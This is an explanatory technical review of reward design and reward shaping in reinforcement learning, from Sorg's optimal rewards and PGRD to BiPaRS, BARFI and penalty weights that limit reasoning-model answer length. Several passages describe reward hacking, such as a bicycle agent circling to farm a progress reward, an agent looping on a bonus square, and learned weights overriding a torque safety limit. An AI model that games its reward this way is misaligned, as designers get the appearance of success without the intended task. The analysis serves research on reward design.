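
With the designer's reward, the limited bird kept returning to the same spot. The best reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and neglected actions a weight of 0.989, so trying a long-neglected action could earn the bird more than six times as much as eating a worm.

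The best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish is worth 1. Worms are easy to get, but to catch a fish the agent must carry a worm around barriers to another corner without eating it. A Q-learning agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn this. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward made worms very attractive and heavily penalised fish, because an agent that learned to fish would not have had time to make up the score it lost while learning. At 26,000 steps, the best reward instead made fish attractive and penalised worms. Agents that kept the designer's ranking did not switch to fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps, and even with longer lifetimes they scored about 450 points less than agents with the best reward.

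### Policy Gradient for Reward Design

Sorg found these rewards by brute-force search, training agents under many candidate rewards and comparing their scores. Sorg, Singh and Lewis had already published a method for tuning the reward during a single agent's lifetime, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010).

The agent's reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(o,a;\theta) = \theta^{\top}\varphi(o,a)$, where $o$ is what the agent observes and $a$ is an action. Features such as the time since a visit also depend on the agent's history. The agent scores each action by planning to a fixed depth $d$ with a model $T$, which gives the probability of each next observation:

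$$Q^d(o,a) = R(o,a;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o'|o,a)\,\max_b Q^{d-1}(o',b), \qquad Q^0 = R$$

The factor $\gamma$, which is 0.95 in the foraging experiments, makes later rewards count for less. The agent then picks an action at random, with probability $\mu(a)$ proportional to $e^{\tau Q^d(o,a)}$. When $\tau$ is large, it chooses the action with the highest $Q^d(o,a)$ almost every time.

To find out how a weight affects the designer's score, PGRD chains two gradients. One measures how the score changes with the probabilities of the agent's actions, which standard policy-gradient methods estimate from experience. The other measures how those probabilities change with the reward weights:

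$$\nabla_\theta \log \mu(a) = \tau\Big[\nabla_\theta Q(a) - \sum_b \mu(b)\,\nabla_\theta Q(b)\Big]$$

(The 2010 paper leaves out the $\mu(b)$ inside the sum, and Sorg's thesis restores it.) Because the reward is linear, $\nabla_\theta Q(a)$ is the discounted total of each feature that the agent expects to collect if it takes action $a$ and then follows its plan. The bracket therefore compares the chosen action with the agent's average action, feature by feature.

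At each step, PGRD adds this gradient to a fading record $z$ of recent choices, and then changes the weights in proportion to the designer's reward $r$:

$$z_{t+1} = \beta z_t + \nabla_\theta \log \mu(a_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha_t\,(r_{t+1} z_{t+1} - \lambda\theta_t)$$

The decay $\beta$ sets how far back the credit reaches, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ pulls the weights towards zero.

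Suppose a bird with planning depth 0 can go left, where the neglect feature is 0.9, or right, where it is 0.1. The weight on neglect is zero, so the bird is equally likely to go either way. With $\tau$ at 100, going left adds 100 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 40 to the record. If the bird finds a worm five steps later, a decay of 0.9 per step has reduced the 40 to 23.6. With a step size of 0.0007, no pull towards zero and no credit for the choices in between, the weight on neglect rises to about 0.017. Given the same choice again, the bird would go left 79% of the time.

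One worm can change behaviour that much even if the bird found it by luck. Over many worms, the credit given for luck tends to cancel out if the steps are small enough. The right step size depends on the units of the designer's reward, because multiplying every $r$ by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$ by ten when $\lambda$ is zero. With PGRD, the designer doesn't have to guess the reward weights but does have to set two other numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

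Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, $\lambda$ is above zero, the agent's model stays fixed and a few technical conditions hold. They settle where the estimated gradient of the score balances the pull towards zero. This point is typically near a local optimum, where no small change in the weights would help, although a very different reward might still do better. The theorem does not directly cover the experiments, which used a constant step size, set $\lambda$ to zero and, in two of the four cases, let the agent learn its model during the run.

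### The foraging experiments

In these experiments, Sorg and colleagues made each move fail with probability 0.1 and send the bird in a random direction. They tested planning depths from 0 to 6, each with tuning on and off, over 5,000 steps and 130 trials. The bird's reward started equal to the designer's, so with tuning off the bird planned with the designer's reward.

At depth 6 the bird can always plan as far as the worm, and tuning made no difference. At every smaller depth, the tuned birds ate significantly more worms than the untuned ones. Both kinds were also learning a model of the grid, so better models cannot explain the gap. However, Sorg and colleagues chose the best step size and decay separately for each depth. The best step sizes ranged from 0.00005 to 0.01, so a designer who picked one at random could expect worse results.

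The results also depended on which features the designer supplied, since tuning adjusts only their weights. When the reward had a separate weight for every combination of observation and action, birds at all depths approached the best possible score. When it used a few features based on how recently the bird had visited each place, birds at depths 3 to 5 approached that score sooner, but those at depths 0 to 2 levelled off below it.

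In a second experiment, the bird planned with a map that left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, so Sorg and colleagues ran it for 50,000 steps. Deeper planning slowed the bird further, and the fastest learner was the depth-0 bird, which never consults the map. But birds at every depth eventually reached the best score, because a sufficiently flexible reward can cancel out the errors in a map. Take any table $C(o,a)$ of scores that would produce good behaviour. An agent that plans indefinitely far ahead will arrive at exactly those scores if its reward is

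$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o'|o,a)\,\max_{a'} C(o',a')$$

The subtracted term removes whatever the planner is about to add, whether or not the map is right. Such a reward is in effect a set of behavioural instructions for one particular planner. If a programmer later corrected the map, the reward would still contain the old corrections, and the bird could behave worse.

The third experiment again hid the worm unless the bird was standing on it. With the recency features, tuning improved the score at every planning depth, though only slightly at depth 0. Without tuning, birds that planned ahead did worse than the one that did not, because their plans relied on wrong information about where the worms were.

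### Agents that are still learning

PGRD tunes the reward of a planner whose behaviour changes as soon as its reward does. Most modern agents instead store their behaviour in a neural network, which training changes slowly. Zheng, Oh and Singh extended the method to them in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018). A second network with parameters $\theta$ produces a learned reward, and the policy, with parameters $w$, trains on the task reward plus a small multiple of the learned one. The learned reward trains on the task reward alone. Each round has two updates:

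$$w' = w + \alpha\nabla_w J^{\text{task+learned}}(w), \qquad \theta' = \theta + \beta\,\nabla_{w'}J^{\text{task}}(w')\,\nabla_\theta w'$$

$J$ is the expected total of the rewards named in its superscript, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now both step sizes. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta w'$, measures how a different learned reward would have changed the policy update just made. If more reward for jumping would have produced more jumping, and jumping leads to points, the reward for jumping goes up. The calculation covers only this one policy update, so it can miss a reward that slows the agent at first but helps much later, such as a reward for learning to fish.

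Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games. The agent with a learned reward beat the standard agent on all of them, by more than 10% on nine. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they tried up to 24 combinations of settings for each game and reported the best, while the standard agent kept its default settings. They ran a fairer test on five simulated bodies that had to learn to move, with task rewards arriving only every 20 steps and no adjustment of the settings for each body. The learned reward improved performance on four of the bodies and reduced it on the fifth, a four-legged body called Ant.

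Policies trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as policies trained on both rewards for three of the five bodies. They did worse for one body and better for another. The learned reward evidently encoded much of the task, even though nobody had written a description of it into the reward.

### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used evolution instead of a gradient for the outer level. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry the other side's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Agents learned nothing when their only reward was a single win or loss after 4,500 actions.

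Each agent therefore had its own weights for 13 game events, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team score. The designers fixed the signs in advance, so a capture by the opponents always counted against the agent, but the starting sizes ranged from 0.1 to 10. Thirty agents trained together, each maximising its own weighted sum of events. The outer level worked as follows:

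1. Pair an agent with another from the population and estimate its chance of winning from their Elo ratings, a measure of skill based on past results.
2. If the estimated chance is below 70%, the weaker agent copies the stronger one's policy, event weights and training settings.
3. Raise or lower an inherited value by 20%, with a probability of 5%.
4. Let the agent train for 1,000 games before changing it again.

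If the 5% chance applies to each weight separately, about half of all copies keep all 13 event weights unchanged. Doubling a weight takes at least four increases. Because every change is a percentage of the current weight, no weight can reach zero or change sign, so this method could never produce the kind of reversal Sorg found in Fish-or-Bait.

During 450,000 training games, the weight on picking up the opponents' flag started high and then fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for opponents' captures doubled. Agents also defended their base more towards the end. Jaderberg and colleagues used Quake's standard points as a hand-set comparison. Those points don't penalise a player when the opponents capture a flag, so preventing a capture earns nothing in itself. Agents trained on those points by playing against themselves levelled off below strong human players, while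 the full system became much better than those players.

The full system also had a more elaborate memory, so rewards don't explain the whole gap. A cooperative version of the game without opponents isolates the effect of the evolved rewards. Agents from a population that trained on Quake's points captured 14 flags per match there, and otherwise identical agents with evolved rewards captured 23. Jaderberg and colleagues did not train agents from the start on the final weights, so it remains unclear whether changing the weights during training mattered. An agent that copies a winner also copies its policy, so poor weights can spread along with a good policy.

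### What came after

Bahrpeyma describes a line of two-level methods that includes PGRD, Zheng and colleagues' method, and later ones that learn how far to trust the designer's hints. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) also cites Zheng and colleagues' work. At the outer level, more recent systems often use a language model, which can rewrite the reward's formula as well as its weights. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites several of these systems, including Eureka, R*, LaRes and Reward Design Agent.

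### Faithful to the score

A reward tuned in this way can serve the designer well without resembling what the designer wants. The bird's best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for neglected actions, which would suggest to a reader that it was built to explore. A bird with better foresight might well act that way if given the same reward. The designer therefore has to judge the reward by the results it produces in the agent that will use it.

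How well a tuned reward works in another environment depends on what the two environments have in common. Sorg tuned weights in a world with a dark room, where the agent could not tell two squares apart, and in another where a fan blew it away from the worm. In both, the best reward penalised the agent for entering places that its model predicted badly. With the dark-room reward, the agent got 0.0782 worms per step in the windy world, compared with 0.0806 with the reward tuned there and 0.0335 with the designer's own reward. The agent was the same in both worlds and had the same weakness. In Fish-or-Bait, by contrast, extending the agent's lifetime by 1,000 steps was enough to make the old reward wrong.

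Errors in the designer's score do less harm if they are the same everywhere. Suppose a detector counts worms, registers a share $d$ of those eaten and fires by mistake on a share $f$ of all other steps. A bird that eats $U$ worms per step then has a measured score of

$$dU + f(1-U) = f + (d-f)\,U$$

As long as $d$ is larger than $f$, the reward that maximises the measured score also maximises the number of worms eaten. If the detector misses half the worms at random, the designer doesn't need to correct for it, although tuning will be slower. The delivery robot needed twice the penalty when its bumper missed half of all collisions because, in that case, the faulty sensor fed directly into the training reward.

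Errors tied to one place are far more damaging. Suppose a patch of light at the end of one corridor sets off the detector on 20% of the steps the bird spends there. Sitting in the light then scores 0.2 per step, while even the bird that remembers where it has looked eats only 0.115 worms per step. A bird with a fixed bonus for exploring would keep moving and lose little to the fault. PGRD, if it found the light at all, would adjust the bonus until the bird sat still there.

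Wins in Capture the Flag are a better score because the game's rules define them exactly, but they depend on the opponents. The agents evolved to beat one another. In games with 40 human players, pairs of agents captured 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. Two professional games testers then practised for six hours on one fixed map, worked out which routes the agents preferred, and began to beat them consistently by avoiding those routes. On maps that changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

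Designers can also alter the score for technical reasons and end up tuning the reward to raise a slightly different quantity. In the Atari experiments, Zheng and colleagues limited each change in score to between −1 and 1, so an event worth 200 points counted the same as one worth 10.

Sorg assumes throughout that designers know their own preferences, but gives an example in which they do not. A designer rewards a self-driving car for arriving and penalises it for crashing, then finds it driving on the shoulder, because the reward does not penalise that. If the designer's score has the same gap, tuning the reward to raise the score can only make the car better at driving on the shoulder.

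## Shaping rewards that may be harmful: learning how much to trust them

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, adding a shaping reward for progress. As Bahrpeyma recounts, the agent learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. An agent that is rewarded for getting closer and not penalized for moving away can earn the same reward on every lap, much as a Nomad 200 robot can by shuttling back and forth in front of a wall.

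Designers often have a shaping reward that might help the agent or mislead it. They can restrict it to a form that cannot change which policy is best, or they can let the learning algorithm adjust its weight based on the agent's results.

### Why the extra terms cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell took the first approach in 1999. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns, on top of the task reward,

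$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a path of $T$ steps, the discounted total of these extra terms is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice with the same discount, added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so it cancels. If the task continues indefinitely and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent has no influence over its starting state, so shaping adds the same constant to every policy's total and the best policy stays the best.

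Suppose the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal in metres, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. From 100 metres away, it rides 10 metres closer in one step and back again in the next. The first step earns 0.99 × (−90) + 100 = 10.9 points. The second earns 0.99 × (−100) + 90 = −9, which discounting reduces to −8.91. The total is 1.99 points, the same as if the bicycle had stood still for both steps. A single move can still earn a positive reward, as Bahrpeyma points out, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

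When a task ends, the potential of the final state remains in the sum, so designers usually set the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. If a fallen bicycle kept the potential of the place where it fell, falling 10 metres from the goal would score higher than falling 60 metres away.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other shaping reward for moves between states is safe in every environment. Their theorem doesn't establish whether a particular potential helps. In 2003 Wiewiora showed that, for a Q-learning agent that keeps its estimates in a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting those estimates at the potentials. A poor potential therefore gives such an agent poor initial estimates, which it has to unlearn.

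### Potentials that change during learning

A fixed potential contains only what the designer knew at the start. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to a potential $\Phi_k$ that can change at every step:

$$F_k(s,s') = \gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

The shaping reward uses the same version of the potential when the agent arrives in a state and when it next leaves that state, so the two terms still cancel. A designer can therefore vary the weight on a hint without changing the best policy, as long as the weight goes inside the potential, which makes the shaping reward $\gamma w_{k+1}\Phi(s') - w_k\Phi(s)$.

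Multiplying the finished shaping reward by a changing weight does not have this property. Suppose there is no discounting, and the weight is 1 when the bicycle is 100 metres from the goal and 0.5 when it is 90 metres away. Riding 10 metres closer earns 10 points and riding back loses only 5, so every lap earns 5 points and the bicycle can start circling again.

Stored experience causes a subtler problem. Many agents keep past moves in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, but the potential may have changed since those moves were made. Suppose the buffer contains the ride from 100 to 90 metres, which earned 10 points without discounting, and the potential has since changed from minus the distance to minus twice the distance. Scoring both ends of the move with the new potential gives −180 + 200 = 20 points. If a program updates only the arrival term, the result is −180 + 100 = −80 points,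 which heavily penalises the agent for riding towards the goal.

Bahrpeyma's analysis separates these two cases. The mixed version breaks the cancellation, so the guarantee no longer holds. Consistent re-scoring keeps the safe form at each moment, but the agent then faces a series of problems with the same best policy and different values to estimate. The theorem does not establish that learning converges under those conditions. When the potential comes from the agent's own value estimates, as it does in several recent methods, the cancellation argument applies to a much larger problem whose state includes those estimates, and Bahrpeyma warns against reading it as a result about the original task.

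### BiPaRS: a learned weight on a supplied reward

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, took the second approach. They accept any shaping reward $f$, whatever its form, and multiply it by a learned weight:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the task reward and $z_\phi$ is a small neural network, with parameters $\phi$, that can give each state and action a different weight. A weight of 1 uses the hint as supplied, 0 ignores it, and a negative weight reverses it. The method, BiPaRS, has the same two levels as Sorg's. The policy trains on $\tilde r$, and the tuning rule changes $\phi$ to raise the total of $r$ alone.

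To do this, the tuning rule needs to know how a slightly different weight would have changed the policy. Hu and colleagues approximate the answer in three ways. *Explicit mapping* feeds the weight into the policy network as an extra input, so the network itself shows how behaviour responds to it. *Meta-gradient learning* works backwards through the most recent policy update, as Zheng and colleagues' method does:

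$$\nabla_\phi\theta' \approx \alpha\sum_i g_i \sum_t \gamma^t f_{i,t}\,\nabla_\phi z_{i,t}$$

The policy has parameters $\theta$ before the update and $\theta'$ after it, and $\alpha$ is the step size. For each sampled action $i$, $g_i$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely, and $f_{i,t}$ and $z_{i,t}$ are the shaping reward and its weight $t$ steps later. The inner sum measures how different weights would have changed the shaping reward that followed the action, and $g_i$ converts this into a change in the policy. *Incremental meta-gradient learning* also carries forward the effects of earlier updates. The full method needs second derivatives, which require computation that grows with the cube of the number of policy parameters. For a simulated humanoid, Hu and colleagues had to shrink the policy network and leave those derivatives out.

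The first test of BiPaRS used a helpful shaping reward. In the cartpole task, an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps and loses 1 point if it fails. The shaping reward was 0.1 whenever the agent pushed towards the side to which the pole was leaning. When the agent could choose between only two pushes, PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, levelled off at 170 steps without the shaping reward and came close to 200 with it. Adding the shaping reward directly worked about as well as learning a weight for it. When the agent chose the exact force instead, the two meta-gradient versions of BiPaRS raised their average weights from 1.0 to 1.5 and 1.8.

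### Deliberately harmful shaping

Hu and colleagues then turned the hint against the task. The agent now lost 0.1 points whenever the pole's angle became smaller, which penalised exactly the behaviour that keeps the pole up. Agents that simply added this reward performed poorly throughout. So did agents using dynamic potential-based advice, a method that converts arbitrary rewards into potentials. (It once came with a claim to preserve the best policy, but Bahrpeyma notes that later work found the argument incorrect.)

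BiPaRS largely recovered from the harmful shaping. When the agent chose the exact force, explicit mapping reached 130 steps, and the meta-gradient versions came very close to the roughly 180 steps that PPO reached without shaping. When the agent had only two possible pushes, the meta-gradient versions did better than unshaped PPO. Their weights had become negative, which turns penalties into bonuses. For example, a weight of −2 turns a penalty of 0.1 into a bonus of 0.2. When Hu and colleagues kept the learned weights and trained new policies from scratch, those policies learned faster and ended up better than those of unshaped PPO.

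Shaping rewards that are always wrong are as informative as ones that are always right, so BiPaRS only had to reverse their sign. Random shaping rewards contain no useful information to recover. When they were spread randomly between −1 and 1, the best BiPaRS result was about 170 steps with a continuous force and 150 with two pushes. BiPaRS still beat the other ways of using the random rewards, but PPO with no shaping did better in both cases, so a designer would have done better to remove them.

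The step sizes used for the weights in these tests favour BiPaRS. The step size was 0.00001 with the helpful hint and fifty times larger, 0.0005, with the harmful and random ones. Hu and colleagues say they wanted the weights to move away from 1 quickly in the harder tests. A designer who does not know whether a hint is harmful cannot choose the step size this way. The larger step might also have worked with the helpful hint, but Hu and colleagues do not report trying it.

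They report that learning was better and faster with a single weight for all states than with the neural network when the shaping reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. The network was worth its extra complexity only when the shaping reward's quality varied. In a further test, the shaping reward was right when the pole leaned one way and wrong when it leaned the other. BiPaRS performed best in that test, and the single weight lost its advantage.

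Hu and colleagues also ran experiments on five bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with a shaping reward for keeping the average joint torque below 0.25. The task reward mostly measures speed, which conflicts with gentle movement. On Hopper, a one-legged body, the meta-gradient versions scored far higher than every comparison method. Their torque first fell, then rose again as the weights began to counteract the shaping reward. Hu and colleagues had borrowed the torque limit from work that used it as a safety constraint. They state that they cared only about the task reward, and by that measure overriding the limit succeeded.

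### Behaviour alignment reward functions

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, give the tuning rule more freedom. In their smaller tasks the training reward is

$$r_\phi = \phi_1 + \phi_2\,r_p + \phi_3\,r_{\text{aux}}$$

where $r_p$ is the task reward, $r_{\text{aux}}$ is the designer's hint and the three $\phi$s are learned functions of the state. The rule can therefore reweight both rewards in every state and add a term of its own. It also learns the discount factor, with a penalty for high values. This favours rewards that show soon after an action whether it was a good one.

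Their method, BARFI, differs from BiPaRS in how it traces the effect of the reward on the policy. Suppose training has converged, so the average policy update is zero. If the reward then changes slightly, the policy must move until the update is zero again, and the size of that move is

$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\phi} = -H^{-1}A$$

Here $A$ is the rate at which the update changes with the reward parameters, and $H$ is the rate at which it changes with the policy parameters. The formula describes where training ends up instead of what one update does, and it requires no record of the intermediate steps. In practice, Gupta and colleagues make 15 policy updates between changes to the reward instead of waiting for convergence, and they approximate $H^{-1}$ with a short series.

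They tested the method on a longer version of cartpole, with a maximum score of 500, and on MountainCar, where a car must build up momentum to leave a valley and scores 1 for reaching the top. In cartpole, the helpful hint gave 5 points for matching the action of a well-tuned controller and deducted 1 for any other action, while the misleading hint reversed the signs. In MountainCar, one hint rewarded pushing in the direction of travel, a strategy known to work, and the other rewarded speed, which is only loosely related to success.

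| Use of the hint | Cartpole, helpful | Cartpole, misleading | MountainCar, helpful | MountainCar, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added as supplied | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the misleading hint, BARFI's agent kept the pole up for 476 steps, compared with 9 for the agent that trusted the hint. BARFI scored 2% less than simple addition when the hint was helpful, which is a small loss in exchange for protection against a misleading one. Gupta and colleagues list one set of settings for each task, with no separate step size for the misleading hint.

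A small grid world reproduced the bicycle's circling. Reaching the goal gave 100 points, and the shaping reward added 50 for each visit to a central square on the way, so two visits gave as much as finishing. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards looped around the centre. BARFI learned a negative weight for the central square, and its agent went to the goal.

### Where potential-based shaping hurt

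In the last row of the table, the cartpole agent performed as badly as possible with good advice and perfectly with bad advice. This does not contradict Ng and colleagues' theorem, which covers only potentials that depend on the state, because the cartpole hint also depends on the agent's action. Gupta and colleagues extended the formula to include actions, as $\gamma r_{\text{aux}}(s',a') - r_{\text{aux}}(s,a)$. They attribute the failure with good advice to the slightly negative reward an agent receives when it follows that advice at every step, which is 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05.

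The cancelling sum also suggests a larger effect, because from any step $t$ onwards the extra terms collapse to $-r_{\text{aux}}(s_t,a_t)$ plus whatever remains at the end of the episode. An ordinary potential leaves the same amount for every action. Here, matching the good controller leaves −5 and departing from it leaves +1, so the learning algorithm credits each departure with 6 extra points. Reversing the hint reverses the credit, which would explain the perfect score. Bahrpeyma mentions a known remedy: advice about actions stays sound if it changes how the agent selects actions but not the reward.

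The speed hint in MountainCar is a different case. Speed is part of the state, so the theorem applies and the hint did not change which policy was best, yet the car never learned to reach the top. A result from Gupta and colleagues may explain why. They prove that in policy-gradient methods, potential-based shaping leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. Adding a potential may therefore not help when the task reward is too rare to learn from.

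### Results without a guarantee

Neither BiPaRS nor BARFI has a proof that the best policy under the tuned reward is the best policy for the task. Bahrpeyma sorts methods by the strongest guarantee that has survived scrutiny and puts both among those that adjust the shaping using measured task performance but have no proof that the optimum is preserved. Of the 21 entries for methods that revise an added reward during learning, six have an exact guarantee, and all six adjust the shaping using the agent's accumulated experience, such as its value estimates. None of the methods that use measured performance has such a guarantee. Bahrpeyma stresses that this describes the reviewed methods and does not prove that a performance-based method can't have an exact guarantee.

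Some methods fall between the two approaches. Marom and Rosman (2018) start from the designer's beliefs about the reward and let the influence of those beliefs fade as evidence accumulates. Under suitable conditions, a Q-learning agent then learns the best policy for the original task. Forbes and colleagues (2025) use the agent's value estimates to correct a bonus at each step, so that an action that is worse for the task stays worse after the bonus. This guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies.

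### Tuning on environments the agent never trains in

BiPaRS and BARFI measure the task reward in the environment where the agent trains, so their weights may suit only that environment. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues trained agents in one simulated world with standard physics and measured the task reward in 25 others. The tuning rule used only the final scores from those 25 worlds, where two physical properties, such as body mass and floor friction, ranged from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values.

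The shaping reward was a weighted sum of everything the agent observed and did. An evolutionary search proposed 60 sets of weights at a time, trained a policy briefly on each, ranked the policies by their scores in the 25 worlds and moved its next proposals towards the better sets. The best policy of each generation became the starting point for the next. Usaratniwart and colleagues then tested the final policies in 100 new worlds. They compared them with PPO trained in the standard world alone, and with PPO trained directly in all 26 worlds, a technique known as domain randomisation:

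| Body | PPO, one world | Domain randomisation | Tuned shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

The first column shows that a correct reward can still produce a policy that fails elsewhere. PPO trained on the true task reward did well in its own world, but its scores in new worlds stayed low. With tuned shaping, test scores rose along with the scores used for tuning, so there was no sign that the weights had adapted only to the 25 worlds. However, the test worlds came from the same range of conditions, and performance dropped sharply when both physical properties went beyond that range.

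It is less clear that the shaping improved the scores. Keeping the best of 60 policies for up to 100 generations could improve them even with a fixed reward, and Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run that comparison. The search also never settled on a set of weights, which they attribute to short training runs that often ranked the candidates wrongly.

### Seeds and computing time

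Results in reinforcement learning vary with the random seed, which determines the agent's starting point and chance events early in training. PPO's HalfCheetah score of 2,563 has a standard deviation of 1,462 across five runs. Usaratniwart and colleagues found no significant differences between the methods after correcting for multiple comparisons, but their test could not have found any with only five runs per method. The smallest p-value it can produce is 2/252, or 0.0079, which is above their corrected threshold of 0.00625. On the pendulum and Hopper, tuned shaping reached that minimum against PPO, meaning every tuned run beat every PPO run. Hu and colleagues used 20 seeds for their main cartpole experiments and 10 for MuJoCo.

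Running more seeds takes a lot of computation when each one includes a search over rewards. A full run of the evolutionary method takes 60 × 100 × 81,920 steps, or about 492 million, after 30 million steps of ordinary training. Domain randomisation did about as well with 50 million steps in total, so the search is mainly useful when the designer can get scores but not detailed records. Usaratniwart and colleagues give the example of a client that runs a security agent on a private copy of its network and reports only the result.

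BARFI needs far less computation for each run, but it has 14 settings where the plain algorithm has 4. Gupta and colleagues used 15 to 16 years of single-thread processor time on their experiments. As with PGRD, the step sizes mattered a great deal and most other settings much less.

### When the task reward is missing or wrong

All three methods assume the task reward is correct, and they need it to arrive often enough to guide changes to the weights. In cartpole, the agent loses a point each time it fails, so evidence accumulates quickly. In MountainCar, a car that never reaches the top scores zero whatever the weights are, so the tuning rule has no information about how to change them. Designers add shaping rewards mainly because the task reward is rare, but that is also when it is hardest to learn how much to trust them.

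An incorrect task reward is more dangerous, because the shaping reward may be the only part of the training reward that covers what the task reward omits. Suppose the delivery robot's short route saves 4 points but runs past glass doors that its bumper never registers. The designer knows about the doors and adds a shaping penalty of 5 points for driving close to glass. At a weight of 1, the long route is better by 1 point, so the robot takes it. But the recorded task reward is 4 points higher on the short route, so a rule like BiPaRS would lower the weight. Once the weight falls below 0.8, the penalty is worth less than 4 points and the robot switches to the short route. It then starts hitting the doors, even though its recorded task reward has improved.

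The learned weights also overrode the torque limit in the MuJoCo experiments, although Hu and colleagues intended that result. A designer who wants such a limit to hold has to put it into the task reward or enforce it separately. Potential-based shaping would not help the robot either, because it preserves the best policy for the recorded task reward, and that policy drives past the glass.

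## Reasoning models with a length limit: penalty weights that rise and fall

A designer can enforce a limit with a rule that raises a penalty weight until the agent stays within that limit, such as the torque limit that Hu and colleagues' learned weights overrode. Developers use such rules to control the length of answers from reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering.

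If a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, extra text carries no penalty, so it is worth writing if there is even a slight chance that it helps. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on correctness alone. Its answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. But on the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, its answers became shorter and more accurate.

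A fixed penalty on length is the obvious remedy, but its effect depends heavily on its weight. *When Rewards Disagree* compares several weights, each requiring a separate training run, on the task of finding when an event happens in a video. With no length term, 42.1% of answers overlapped the true time span by at least half, and answers averaged 1,180 tokens. With a weight of 1, the figures were 42.9% and 931 tokens. A weight of 4 cut the average to 468 tokens, but the share of answers with at least half overlap fell to 37.8%.

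### Deriving the weight from a limit

To derive the weight from a limit, let $r$ be the task reward, $L$ the length of an answer and $B$ the permitted average length. The problem is to maximise $E[r]$ subject to $E[L] \le B$. Lagrange's method combines the reward and the limit into one expression with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \; E[r] - \lambda\left(\frac{E[L]}{B} - 1\right)$$

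The bracketed term is the relative overshoot. If the policy exceeds the limit, this term is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ can make the whole expression arbitrarily low. If the policy meets the limit, the expression is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, or at any $\lambda$ when the average is exactly at the limit, and only the task reward remains. The policy that does best against the worst choice of $\lambda$ is therefore the best policy within the limit.

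Training alternates between the two variables. The policy trains for one step with $\lambda$ held fixed. Then $\lambda$ moves a small step in the direction that lowers the expression, which means adding the overshoot times a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar L}{B} - 1\right)\right\}$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average length in the latest batch. If $\lambda$ settles above zero at the exact solution, its value is the rate at which reward would rise as the limit is loosened. At $\lambda = 0.2$, loosening the limit by 1% would raise accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

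### How fast the weight moves

In the *When Rewards Disagree* run, the penalty weight starts at 1 and is capped at 5, with a step size of 0.01 and a limit of 2,500 tokens. If responses average 5,000 tokens, they exceed the limit by 100%, so the weight rises by 0.01 per step and reaches the cap in 400 steps. If they average 2,000 tokens, the weight falls by 0.002 per step and takes 2,500 steps to drop from the cap to zero. Responses in the actual runs averaged about 2,500 to 3,100 tokens, a range in which the weight changes by at most 0.0024 per step.

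The cap is high enough that a short wrong answer can outscore a long correct one. In that system, a correct multiple-choice answer earns 2 points, and the length reward falls from 1 to 0 between 1,596 and 4,096 tokens. At a weight of 1, even the longest answer loses only 1 point for length, so a correct answer always outscores a wrong one in the same format. At a weight of 5, every additional 1,000 tokens in that range lowers the score by 2 points, as much as a correct answer earns.

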